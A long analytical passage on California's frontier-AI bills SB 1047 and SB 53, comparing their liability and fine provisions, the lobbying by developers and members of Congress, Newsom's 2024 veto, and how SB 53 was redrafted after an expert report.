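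Wiener summarized the duty in the final bill as testing for the ability to cause catastrophic harm and taking "reasonable steps" if the tests found it. He told Lofgren that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards body, had already published draft guidance, and that the largest developers had promised this kind of testing to the White House and at a summit in Seoul. He wrote that legislators would never pass a law if they waited for completely clear standards. The final bill did not require developers to guarantee that their technology would never do harm, but Ng continued to argue against it on the ground that no company can guarantee this. He compared developers to the maker of an electric motor, who cannot know whether a customer will put it in a blender or a bomb.

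Wiener's reply answers the claim that compliance was impossible. Reasonable care depends on what is known at the time, so a developer that used the best tests available in 2024 and acted on the results would have had a good defense even if those tests later proved inadequate. Companies would still have faced uncertainty, since no court had yet decided what counts as reasonable care in training a frontier model.

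The limits of current testing are a more serious problem for the bill's supporters. If the best available test missed a dangerous ability, a careful company's model could have passed it, and the company could have released the model while complying fully with the bill. The auditor would have checked whether the company took the steps the bill required, and might have had no better test to offer.

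## Liability for harm in SB 1047 and fines for non-compliance in SB 53

The two bills differ most in what the state could do to a company that violated them. SB 1047 would have let the state sue a developer for damage caused by its carelessness and seek a fine that rose with the cost of the model. SB 53 only lets the state fine a developer for breaking its rules, up to $1 million per violation, regardless of how much damage results.

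### How a case under SB 1047 would have worked

Suppose a company spends $1 billion on computing power to train a model. Its safety and security protocol promises that outside specialists will test whether the model can help someone attack a power grid. The company skips the test to release the model sooner. Criminals then use the model to cause $700 million in damage to a grid.

Only the attorney general could have sued the company for this under SB 1047. The bill gave the grid's owners no new right to sue.

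The attorney general would first have had to prove that the company broke one of the bill's rules. That is easy here, because developers had to follow their protocols as written. If the company had run the test badly instead of skipping it, the case would probably have turned on whether it took reasonable care. The California Legislature's final text listed four factors for courts to weigh:

- the quality of the company's protocol;
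- how faithfully the company followed it;
- whether it was better or worse than the protocols of developers with comparably powerful models;
- how rigorously the company investigated, documented and managed the risk of critical harm.

None of these was conclusive. A company that did as much as its competitors would have had a decent defense, but a court could still have found the whole industry careless.

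To win a fine, the attorney general also had to show that the violation caused death, injury, or damage to or theft of property, or that it posed an imminent threat to public safety. A single injury could have been enough, because the harm did not have to be a critical harm. In the example, proving causation is the difficult step, because the company would argue that the test might have missed the danger or that the criminals would have succeeded anyway.

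If the attorney general won, the court could have fined the company up to 10% of the market cost of the computing used to train the model, or up to 30% for a later violation. It could also have awarded uncapped damages for the loss, and punitive damages, which in California require malice, oppression or fraud. The fines would have gone into a state law-enforcement fund. The final text did not specify who would receive the damages, although the February text had included the phrase "persons aggrieved".

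SB 1047 would have voided contract terms that shifted liability for harm from the developer to users. If related companies had unreasonably arranged their corporate structure to avoid paying, a court could have made each of them responsible for the full amount.

### How enforcement changed between February and August 2024

The enforcement rules in the California Legislature's February text differed from the final ones in almost every respect.

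| | February | Final text, August |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | Had to sue if there was reasonable cause to believe someone was violating the law | Could choose whether to sue |
| Standard for the protocol | "Reasonable assurance" that following it would prevent dangerous models or critical harm | Reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risk |
| Fines | Available without any harm | Only for harm or an imminent threat |
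| Basis of the fine | Cost of developing the model, excluding labor | Market cost of the training compute |
| Injunctions | Only for harm or an imminent threat | No such condition |
| Perjury | Applied to a company's certification that its model lacked hazardous capabilities | Removed |

The August amendments ended fines before any harm had occurred but not, as is sometimes said, all lawsuits. The attorney general could still seek an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, and the amendments loosened the condition for granting one. Anthropic (2024) pointed this out in a letter to Newsom that August, warning that the attorney general could use injunctions to enforce the entire bill before anything had gone wrong. An injunction would not have been easy to get, however, because California courts, Calvin notes, grant one only when a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury.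 A judge might well have stopped the release of a model that could help make a virus, but a missing audit report is a less obvious case for an injunction.

The change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" shifted the legal test from the result to the company's conduct. Under the earlier wording, a protocol that failed to prevent a disaster would, in hindsight, have offered little assurance, and the company would have had to argue that the assurance was still reasonable when it wrote the plan. Judges and juries already assess conduct under negligence law, and they have long experience applying it to new technologies.

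The February text of SB 1047 contained a list very similar to the final bill's four factors for judging reasonable care. The planned Frontier Model Division would have taken that list into account when drafting model jury instructions for lawsuits by people whom an AI model had injured. In a July letter to the Assembly's appropriations committee, Anthropic (2024) asked for a clause making the quality of a company's protocol relevant to whether it had taken reasonable care. The final bill dropped the jury instructions and applied the factors to the attorney general's cases instead.

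The perjury clause probably attracted more attention than it deserved. By early August, it covered a developer's statement of the harms its model might cause and the risk that its protocol would not prevent them. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, accepted that perjury requires a willful falsehood but argued that executives would have to swear to judgments about very uncertain risks and could be prosecuted for omitting one. It also predicted that lawyers would tell companies to list every conceivable danger, making the statements less informative. The second argument is stronger because an executive who honestly misjudges a risk has not committed perjury.

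According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the March version of the bill explicitly protected developers that wrongly ruled out hazardous capabilities in good faith. They would still have complied if they reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until they met the bill's other requirements. Wiener removed the perjury clause in August, but existing law on filing false documents with public agencies still applied.

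### Fines under SB 53

The California Legislature's text of SB 53 allows a fine when a large frontier developer:

- fails to publish or send the state a document the law requires;
- makes a false or misleading statement that the law prohibits;
- fails to report a critical safety incident;
- fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework.

The fine depends on how serious the violation is, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. An earlier draft set the maximum at $10 million.

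SB 53 also places some duties on smaller frontier developers, but it sets no fine for neglecting them. The attorney general might be able to enforce these duties through California's general law against unlawful business practices, or employees might report violations. Apart from those possibilities, the duties are close to voluntary.

SB 53 fines companies for breaking its rules but creates no liability for harm. The San Francisco Public Press treated the $1 million fine as the price of a mass-casualty event, calculating $20,000 per life for 50 victims, but the fine does not depend on casualties. A company that published a weak framework, followed it and obeyed the law's other rules would owe nothing under SB 53 after a disaster. A company that skipped a promised test could owe $1 million even if nobody was harmed.

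SB 53 is stricter in one respect than the bill Newsom vetoed. Under the final text of SB 1047, the attorney general could have fined a company for failing to publish its safety protocol only if the failure caused harm or an imminent threat. SB 53 makes the equivalent failure punishable immediately, which matters because most violations of a disclosure law never cause an accident.

SB 53 does not define what counts as a single violation. If a company skips the same promised test for five models, it has arguably committed five violations, and it may have committed more if it also said publicly that it had run the tests. The $1 million limit applies to each violation, so a company's total fines could exceed it, but the attorney general would need to find a great many violations to reach the sums possible under SB 1047.

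### The largest possible fines

The table compares the maximum fines with annual revenues of $500 million, above which SB 53's fines apply, and $10 billion, the revenue of the hypothetical giant laboratory described earlier.

| Law and model | Maximum fine | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of $10 billion revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, $100 million model, first violation | $10 million | 2% | 0.1% |
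| SB 1047, $100 million model, later violation | $30 million | 6% | 0.3% |
| SB 1047, $1 billion model, first violation | $100 million | 20% | 1% |
| SB 1047, $1 billion model, later violation | $300 million | 60% | 3% |
| SB 53, any frontier model, each violation | $1 million | 0.2% | 0.01% |

A company with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than an hour. Even SB 1047's fines look modest next to that revenue, except for repeated violations involving very expensive models. They would have been most severe for a startup that had raised a lot of money and spent it on one model.

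The damages could have been much larger than the fines. In the power grid example, the company could have owed a $100 million fine and $700 million in damages under SB 1047. Under SB 53, it could owe $1 million for skipping the test and perhaps another $1 million if it falsely announced that it had complied with its framework.

Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with catastrophic risks, told the Public Press that even a low fine sends companies a message, and that without one they would have no reason to comply. Customers and investors would also learn from a lawsuit by the attorney general that a company had broken its safety promises, which could cost the company more than the fine.

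### What injured people can already do

California's general negligence rule makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Both bills expressly preserved other legal remedies, so the grid's owners could sue the developer for negligence whether SB 1047, SB 53 or neither was in force. They would have to show that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it was careless, and that this caused their loss.

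A developer's liability for harm is uncertain when a criminal did the damage. In its July letter, Anthropic gave the example of a terrorist who plans an attack on a laptop. No court would hold the laptop's manufacturer responsible, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent this. Anthropic argued that AI is different because a developer can train a model to refuse to help, and that developers therefore have a duty to investigate catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it. A court might agree, but SB 1047 would have put that duty in a statute.

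Wiener had argued that existing law already made developers liable. Andreessen Horowitz replied that existing liability is narrow, because contracts govern most software use and generally rule out negligence claims for purely financial losses. That limits claims by a developer's customers, but it doesn't protect the developer much against claims by an injured bystander who signed no contract. The firm's claim that SB 1047 went beyond existing law was stronger, because a private plaintiff cannot collect the bill's fines and would rarely get a court order before an accident.

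A framework published under SB 53 could help a private plaintiff. Courts commonly let a jury consider a company's own safety rules as evidence of which precautions were reasonable, although breaking a rule does not by itself prove negligence. Anthropic had similarly described safety protocols as public records of what companies believe reasonable care requires. A developer that promised a test and skipped it would struggle to convince a jury that the test was impractical. The plaintiff might also point to a competitor's stricter framework to show that more was feasible.

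SB 53 has no equivalent of SB 1047's four factors, so a judge would have to decide how much weight a framework deserves. A plaintiff could argue that a developer that violated its framework also broke the law, which can create a presumption of negligence in California. The developer would answer that the legislature left enforcement to the attorney general. Following the framework would not guarantee that the developer avoids liability, because SB 53 gives no immunity to companies that comply.

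Companies can redact trade secrets and some other information from what they publish, but they must keep the unredacted versions for five years. A plaintiff could ask the court to order a company to hand them over.

### The argument over liability

The main argument for liability is that it makes a developer count other people's losses as its own. Suppose a $20 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $5 billion disaster from 1% to 0.5%. The safeguard would prevent $25 million in damage on average (0.5% of $5 billion), so it is worth buying. A developer that would have to pay for all the damage has a financial reason to buy it. A developer that expects to pay only a $1 million fine has almost no financial reason to do so, apart from the harm a disaster would do to its own business.

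Liability also lets the developer choose the safeguard, which Anthropic considered the chief advantage of liability over detailed rules. Anthropic wrote that its leaders had spent months drafting its own safety policy, and that the first product launch under the policy still revealed many ambiguities. A state agency writing rules from outside would presumably have done worse. Anthropic had an obvious interest in avoiding detailed regulation, but it was also offering to pay more if its precautions failed. Under liability, executives who doubted the danger could have ignored it, though their companies could have had to pay for any resulting harm.

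In the same example, liability fails if the developer has only $2 billion to lose, because it will not pay more than that, whatever the damage. The safeguard then saves the developer an average of $10 million, half of what the safeguard costs, so the developer has no financial reason to buy it. This is a serious problem for a bill about catastrophes, because liability gives too little incentive to prevent the worst ones. Compulsory insurance might help, and Anthropic listed insurance regulation among the possible incentives in its August letter, but SB 1047 did not require any insurance.

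*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, a 1984 article by the legal economist Steven Shavell, argues that liability works well when companies understand their risks better than officials do, and that it saves administrative costs because courts act only after harm occurs. Rules set in advance work better when a company could not pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit. Frontier AI developers know far more about their risks than the state does, but they might not be able to pay for a catastrophe, and their part in it could be hard to prove. That seems a good reason to combine liability with some rules set in advance, as SB 1047 did.

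Proving a developer's part in a harm would be hardest when several sources contributed to it. For example, an attacker might combine advice from two models with published research and help from an expert. Calvin explains that SB 1047 would not have made the original developer liable if the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. This is fair to developers, but a court would have to decide what the attacker could have done with different tools.

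The developer of an open model cannot see who uses it or how, so liability for a stranger's misuse might discourage companies from publishing model weights.

Supporters could reply that liability is meant to discourage publication that creates a serious danger. But a company might also withhold a model whose public benefits exceed its risks, because developers of open models give away most of the benefits, such as free use by hospitals and universities, and can still be sued by victims of misuse. This is a better objection than the claim that liability would make open models impossible, although it weakens as the possible harm approaches a catastrophe.

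Andreessen Horowitz also argued that criminal law already covers the gravest harms, since it prohibits biological weapons and large cyberattacks. But those laws punish the attacker and give the developer little reason to test its model or protect it from theft, the precautions that both bills focused on.

SB 53's enforcement rules closely resemble part of what Anthropic proposed in July 2024. The company wanted developers to design and publish their own safety plans. Before any harm occurred, enforcement would focus mainly on whether developers had published their plans, followed them and described them honestly. Anthropic also wanted developers to share liability if a poor plan contributed to a catastrophe, but SB 53 does not include this. In its August letter, Anthropic warned that with transparency alone, companies could declare very weak practices and face only the "very soft incentive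 of public disapproval". SB 53 adds a fine for companies that break their own frameworks, but the fine gives them no reason to write demanding ones. A plaintiff could also use a broken promise in court, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company to promise less.

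## Supporters and opponents of SB 1047, and the governor's veto

When SB 1047 reached Newsom in September 2024, labor unions, AI safety groups and Elon Musk supported it. Most large AI developers, the main business associations and nine California Democrats in Congress opposed it. Anthropic took a position between the two. The legislature had passed the bill by a wide margin. Newsom vetoed it, though he accepted much of its supporters' case in his veto message.

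### Supporters

Three organizations sponsored the bill, which in California means they worked with Wiener on it and lobbied for it. They were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the political arm of a group that studies catastrophic risks from AI; Encode Justice, a youth organization; and Economic Security California Action, an economic-policy group. The Action Fund told Assembly committee staff that the bill would put guardrails on the most powerful systems while helping academics and startups compete, presumably through CalCompute.

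The staff's June 2024 analysis lists 39 supporting organizations. Most were AI safety groups and small technology companies, but a large service workers' union and the Latino Community Foundation were also on the list. Two civil liberties groups, the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Oakland Privacy, said they would support the bill if Wiener amended it. The analysis lists none of the leading AI developers as supporters or opponents.

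The bill's best-known scientific supporters were Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for work that underlies modern AI. In 2023 they and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Signing it didn't commit the company heads to any particular law, but it made it awkward for their companies to dismiss the dangers as science fiction.

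CalMatters reported that Bengio and Musk argued that AI could do significant harm and that the federal government had not done enough about it. Musk called his decision to support the bill "a tough call" in a post that KQED quoted. His company, xAI, was building models large enough to fall under the bill. The bill would also have covered OpenAI, which he had helped found and was by then suing.

In September more than 100 current and former employees of the leading developers wrote to Newsom urging him to sign the bill (Improve the News, *Employees at Meta, OpenAI, Google Sign Letter*). They argued that companies could feasibly test for severe harms and take reasonable precautions. Their view deserves some weight because many of them knew the work firsthand, although they were a small fraction of the companies' staff.

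More than 100 Hollywood figures, including the director J. J. Abrams and the actor Jane Fonda, also wrote to Newsom, presenting the bill as a matter of public safety. SB 1047 did not address Hollywood's usual concerns about AI, which are jobs and the copying of performers' voices and faces.

### Opponents in industry

Most of the bill's opponents said they wanted Congress, rather than California, to regulate AI. OpenAI (2024) told Wiener that it supported federal rules. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, warned that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal efforts. Those efforts consisted largely of guidance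 and voluntary promises. Two years later, Congress had still not passed a general AI law, and Newsom was still complaining about its inaction.

Meta and Google both sent Wiener letters of concern, as ThePrint reported. Meta complained that the bill created "a mandate to meet standards that don't exist" and made unrealistic demands on developers of open models, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Open models were also the main concern of many startups and of academic critics such as Fei-Fei Li. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* describes Wiener facing a skeptical audience at Y Combinator, a company that funds and trains startups. Many of those startups build on open models because they cannot afford to train their own.

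Andreessen Horowitz, which held investments in nearly 100 AI firms, made the fullest case that the bill would hurt startups directly. The bill's $100 million threshold applied to spending on computing for one model, but the firm called it "largely meaningless" because many startups had raised more than that. The firm also counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations and predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year. The 3 × 10^25 threshold applied only to fine-tuning a model the bill already covered. The three models had come from ordinary training runs, well short of the 10^26 operations needed for coverage, so the bill covered none of them.

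The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, told the Assembly committee that the bill's treatment of derivative models favored the largest existing models and would discourage newcomers from training their own.

Andreessen Horowitz's constitutional objection was more substantial. Courts can strike down a state law that burdens trade between states far more than it benefits the state, and the firm argued that SB 1047 did so. It cited *National Pork Producers v. Ross*, a 2023 case in which most US Supreme Court justices still accepted that test. But in the same case, the Court let California keep its ban on selling pork from closely confined pigs, even if the pigs were raised in other states. Opponents would likely have challenged SB 1047 in court, but they were unlikely to win.

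The firm also predicted that developers would leave the state, arguing that California could not regulate what they did elsewhere. It pointed to Apple, HP and Tesla, which had moved their headquarters or built large sites in other states. Those moves came before the bill, so they are weak evidence of its likely effect. A company that moved to Texas and kept selling its model to Californians would still have met SB 1047's definition of a developer, and would have had to persuade a court that the law could not apply to it.

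### The members of Congress

On 15 August 2024, eight House Democrats from California asked Newsom to veto SB 1047 if it reached him. They were Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* called it rare for members of Congress to intervene over state bills.

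Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, issued her own statement instead of signing the letter, though accounts of the dispute often group her with the signers. She called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed" and more harmful than helpful, according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024). Politico suggested a personal motive, since Wiener might one day run against her daughter for Pelosi's seat. Pelosi told KQED that her position had "nothing to do with elections."

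Lofgren and Eshoo explained their reasons at greater length in a 19 August letter to the Assembly's speaker, which the House Science Committee Democrats published. They wrote that the evidence did not yet justify such a restrictive law, and that the bill focused on speculative misuse when scams and faked pornography were already hurting people. They preferred to prevent biological and chemical attacks by controlling the materials and equipment an attacker needs.

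Controls on materials would help whether or not AI contributed to an attack. But they would do little against cyberattacks, the second harm on SB 1047's list, because an attacker needs only a computer. Lofgren and Eshoo also argued that someone in another state could still publish a dangerous model and Californians could download it. This is true of small developers with no ties to California, but it is less convincing for the companies then training the largest models, because most of these companies had their headquarters or a large business in the state.

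The two members had defended California's privacy and clean air rules against federal interference, but said AI was different because of its national and international reach. They wanted the legislature to reject the bill, although they liked parts of it, including the whistleblower protections, CalCompute and the new duty to publish safety plans, and acknowledged that the August amendments had improved it.

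### Anthropic's letters and the August bargain

Wiener had a better chance of winning Anthropic's support than any other developer's. Anthropic trained the kind of models the bill would cover and had said publicly that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. In its letter of 23 July 2024, it opposed the bill as it stood but promised to support it if Wiener made all the changes it requested. If he made only some, it said it "may or may not" support the amended bill.

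The Assembly Appropriations Committee passed the bill on 15 August with many amendments. The table compares Anthropic's main requests with the outcome, based on Calvin's list of amendments and the text of the final bill.

| Anthropic's request in July | Outcome in August |
|---|---|
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division | Adopted, though an existing agency inherited its main tasks |
| Make the quality of a company's safety plan relevant to reasonable care | Adopted |
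| Remove the references to perjury | Adopted |
| Drop a rule requiring uniform public prices for computing and model access | Adopted |
| Have companies publish a redacted safety plan | Adopted |
| Relax the demand to specify tests before training | Adopted |
| Exempt anyone who spends less than $10 million on fine-tuning | Adopted |
| Before any harm, enforce only honesty, the duty to have and follow a plan, and the prevention of imminent catastrophe | Partly adopted: fines required harm or an imminent threat, but injunctions did not |
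| Narrow the whistleblower rules and exclude contractors | Partly adopted: contractors could use the developer's reporting process instead of creating their own |
| Remove the identity checks on customers who rent computing clusters | Rejected |
| Allow 15 days to report a safety incident instead of 72 hours | Rejected |
| Delete the open-ended fourth category of critical harm | Rejected |

In a statement quoted in *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024), Wiener said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others. "Weakens" fairly describes the package as a whole, but a few changes made the bill stricter. The amendments made the rules for auditors binding and let the attorney general seek fines from auditors who knowingly misrepresented something important in a report, neither of which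 Anthropic had requested.

On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom that the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version the company wanted. He thought its "benefits likely outweigh its costs" but said Anthropic was not certain. The main benefit he saw was that every developer would have to adopt a safety plan and describe it honestly. Some companies had no plan, others had been vague about theirs, and no law specifically required them to tell the truth about their tests.

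Critics said that the science of AI safety was too young to legislate on. Amodei agreed that this was a reason to avoid detailed rules, but thought it was also a reason to push companies to develop the science, since they would otherwise spend their money on making models more capable. He expected serious misuse to become possible within one to three years and doubted that Congress would act in time.

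His remaining worries were about how the state would use its powers. If the state agency wrote poor rules for auditors, for example, audits might concentrate on paperwork and neglect safety. He also blamed some of the opposition on the bill's supporters, who had been slow to remove burdens that did little to prevent catastrophe. The letter did not ask Newsom to sign the bill.

The amendments won Wiener little from the industry. OpenAI sent its letter of opposition on the same day that Amodei wrote. Two days later, the California Chamber of Commerce's *Floor Alert* (2024) said that "no amount of fine-tuning" could fix the bill. Wiener could rewrite a clause on perjury or prices, but he had nothing to offer opponents who did not want a state law at all. According to KQED, he also meant the amendments to improve the bill's chances with legislators and Newsom. They may have helped with legislators,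 but Newsom vetoed the bill.

Anthropic was more critical of SB 1047 in 2025, when it endorsed SB 53 and contrasted that bill's disclosure rules with the previous year's "prescriptive technical mandates." That description fits SB 1047's early drafts better than the version that passed, which let developers choose their own tests and safeguards.

### The votes and the polls

The vote counts come from LegiScan's *Votes* and FastDemocracy.

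| Date in 2024 | Vote | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 May | Senate, first passage | 32 | 1 |
| 18 June | Assembly privacy committee | 8 | 0 |
| 2 July | Assembly judiciary committee | 9 | 1 |
| 15 August | Assembly appropriations committee | 11 | 3 |
| 28 August | Assembly, final passage | 48 | 16 |
| 29 August | Senate, agreement to the Assembly's changes | 30 | 9 |

Opposition grew over the summer even as the bill became milder, which suggests the campaign against it influenced wavering legislators more than the amendments did. Another 15 Assembly members cast no vote on 28 August. Some may have been absent, but California legislators also abstain to avoid openly opposing a bill they dislike. News reports that evening, including Ghaffary (2024), gave the Assembly count as 41–9, probably because members can add their votes after the first tally.

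Opinion polls gave sharply different results depending on who paid for them. The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favors regulation, polled Californians in late August and found about 70% in support and 13% opposed. It described a law that would require safety tests and make developers liable for catastrophic harm if they had not taken appropriate precautions, and it mentioned no costs. A California Chamber of Commerce poll found 28% in support and 46% opposed. The chamber described a new state agency, fines of tens of millions of dollars on small startups, and companies leaving California.

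The chamber's wording was the more misleading of the two, since the bill put no duties on a small startup unless it spent at least $10 million on fine-tuning or $100 million on training. But most people had probably never heard of SB 1047, so the answers mainly show how they reacted to two descriptions of it. At most, the polls suggest that Californians liked the idea of safety testing when the question didn't mention costs.

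### The veto message

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September but agreed with its supporters on several points. He wrote that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that "bad actors" must face clear and enforceable consequences. He also disagreed with anyone who thought there was no problem to solve, or that a state should not regulate a technology with implications for national security. He was open to a California-only law if Congress did nothing, and so rejected the main argument made by OpenAI, both chambers of commerce and the House Democrats.

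The first of Newsom's three main reasons for the veto was that a law limited to the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. People might assume, for example, that every AI product on sale had passed a safety check required by the state. But the natural remedy for a law that covers too few dangerous models is to cover more of them, and the veto instead removed the proposed duties for large models without adding any for small ones. Newsom's separate doubts about whether size is a sensible measure of danger had some basis.

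His second reason was that the bill did not account for how and where people used a model, including whether it made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. Those factors help identify harms such as a biased hiring tool or a leak of medical records, but not the catastrophic misuse that SB 1047 targeted, which can start from an ordinary consumer app.

Newsom also objected that the bill applied stringent standards to a large system's "most basic functions." The bill required developers to assess the model as a whole, so a company that already offered a model to the public had no extra duties when it used that model to summarize email. Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, responded in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it. This understates the ban on unreasonably risky releases, but it is closer to the final text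 than Newsom's description. Newsom's objection is stronger for a model that a company used only internally for a harmless task, because the bill required a full assessment of that model too.

Newsom's third reason was that the bill lacked an empirical basis. He wanted a law informed by an "empirical trajectory analysis", which seems to mean a study of how quickly AI systems are gaining abilities and which of those abilities are dangerous. He noted that the federal AI Safety Institute was already writing guidance on national security risks, and that his own administration was studying threats to the state's power, water and other critical infrastructure.

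This is the strongest part of the veto message. Nobody had derived the 10^26 threshold from evidence that models became dangerous at that level of computing power. The Assembly committee's staff, who favored the bill, had written in June that models above the threshold "may end up being completely harmless" and that one a tenth as large might someday cause a critical harm. According to the same staff, the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of the threshold, so the legislature was regulating systems it could not yet examine.

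However, much of the evidence Newsom wanted could come only from the companies. SB 1047 would have required them to test their models, keep detailed records and report incidents, and the state would have learned a lot from the results about where AI was heading. Federal researchers could test a model before release only if its developer agreed. Unless Newsom had another way to get this evidence, it is hard to see how he could insist on it and still act before a catastrophe. He took a first step on the day of the veto by naming a group of experts to advise him.

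Senator Scott Wiener called the veto a setback for public oversight of very large companies, which would continue to face no binding federal restrictions on AI. In the statement published by his office, he objected that Newsom had criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. That objection is fair up to a point, though a law can demand too much of some companies and still miss others. Wiener also called the suggestion that the bill lacked an empirical basis "patently absurd", since leading AI researchers had helped to write it. This doesn't answer Newsom, because experts can help to write a bill without having measured the thing it regulates.

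### Whether politics explains the veto

Many of the bill's supporters believed that Newsom had yielded to pressure and found his reasons afterward. He was widely expected to run for president and would need donors. The bill's opponents included some of the richest companies in his state and Pelosi, one of the most powerful figures in his party. He opened his veto message by noting how many of the world's leading AI companies were in California.

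Newsom's message also left out the complaints that opponents had made all summer about open models, startups and liability. Yet less than two weeks before the veto, he had said at a technology conference that he was worried about the bill's chilling effect, particularly on open-source developers.

However, Newsom was not simply refusing to regulate the industry. He wrote that he had signed over a dozen AI bills in the previous 30 days, although those bills dealt with narrower problems and required less of frontier developers. SB 1047 also had wealthy and famous supporters, and a governor seeking popularity could have found a poll that favored signing it. Lofgren had been making the argument about evidence since August, and she repeated it in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*. Newsom may have adopted the argument because it was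 convenient, but it was a serious objection held by people who had worked on AI policy for years.

Nobody outside Newsom's office can know why he vetoed the bill, so his later conduct is probably a better guide. A year after the veto, he signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and takes no more account of where a model is used, so his objections on those two points can't have been decisive. His demand for evidence fits what he did next somewhat better, since he asked experts for a report and then signed a bill designed to produce more information. But SB 53 also lacked the liability, audits and other strict requirements of SB 1047. Wiener left them out, presumably with the veto in mind, although Newsom's message had not objected to any of them by name.

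## How SB 53 was drafted, narrowed and passed in 2025

### The expert report of June 2025

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked three experts to advise him on rules for frontier AI. They were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford; Jennifer Tour Chayes, dean of computing at the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court who headed the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, which made it hard to dismiss the group as supporters of the bill.

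The group circulated a draft in March 2025 and published its final report on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) took no position on any bill. It offered eight principles in the spirit of "trust but verify", meaning that companies should tell the public how they handle their models' risks and outsiders should be able to check those claims.

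Newsom had demanded evidence, so the group had to decide what counts as evidence about a technology whose worst effects haven't happened yet. Bommasani and colleagues judged the science of testing AI too immature for anything comparable to medicine's randomized trials. They therefore also counted simulations, adversarial tests (in which testers try to make a model misbehave) and the history of other industries. They recommended "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules that produce the information later rules will need.

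Much of the history concerned industries that disclosed less than they knew. Tobacco companies concealed their knowledge that smoking causes lung cancer, and energy companies' own simulations had predicted serious and perhaps irreversible harm. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because a developer may not know what its own model can do. The group acknowledged this, writing that disclosure can only reveal what developers know and calling third-party risk assessment "essential". Legislative staff quoted these passages in *SB 53*, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis.

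The staff also quoted two company warnings the group had cited. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Google thought a revised Gemini model might within months be able to help significantly with major cyberattacks. Although companies benefit from hinting that their products are powerful, these were specific statements about the companies' own tests, and they were closer to the "trajectory analysis" Newsom had asked for than anything legislators had in 2024.

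The group proposed requiring developers to report incidents and allowing users to report them too. It said whistleblower protection that covers only reports of lawbreaking is too narrow, because releasing a model in breach of the company's own safety policy may be dangerous but legal. It accepted training compute as an easy first filter for deciding which companies deserve scrutiny, but warned against thresholds based on company size, because a small developer can build an influential and risky model.

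None of the eight principles covers shutting models down or holding developers liable for harm. A passage the staff quoted does mention liability, but as an argument for disclosure, because a company that can show it followed good practice might face less of it. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025), from a firm that tracks state legislation, describes the draft report's close match with the vetoed bill as surprising. The two overlap on safety plans, outside checks and whistleblowers, but the principles include nothing like SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky releases, which was probably the bill's most demanding provision.

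### From a whistleblower bill to a transparency bill

For its first six months, SB 53 was a small bill that would have protected whistleblowers at AI companies and revived CalCompute, the public computing cluster from SB 1047. MultiState reported that some AI safety advocates were disappointed because the bill had no reporting or auditing requirements. The Senate passed this version on 28 May with no votes against, so the vote is little evidence of what senators thought of the final law.

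Senator Scott Wiener rewrote the bill three weeks after the expert report. In a press release of 9 July, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he said that the largest developers would have to publish their safety protocols and risk evaluations and report the most serious incidents to the attorney general. He linked the new duties to the report's recommendations and to voluntary commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made. He ended one social media message about the bill with "No liability." He had thus dropped liability, the most contested part of SB 1047, before negotiations over the new text began.

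A week later, the Assembly's privacy committee made the bill stricter. Its staff argued that the July text followed the "trust" part of the group's motto but not the "verify" part, and compared self-assessment to letting students grade their own exams. Wiener agreed to require annual independent audits starting in 2030. The auditor would have checked whether a company followed its safety protocol, and whether the protocol was clear enough to judge compliance. The company would have sent the attorney general a summary.

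Commenters on the draft expert report had warned that AI auditing had few standards and that auditors struggled to get access to models. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied that a legal requirement would help create a market for audits, and that four years gave that market time to grow. Their argument seems right about demand, but it is harder to say whether four years would also have produced good tests for auditors to use.

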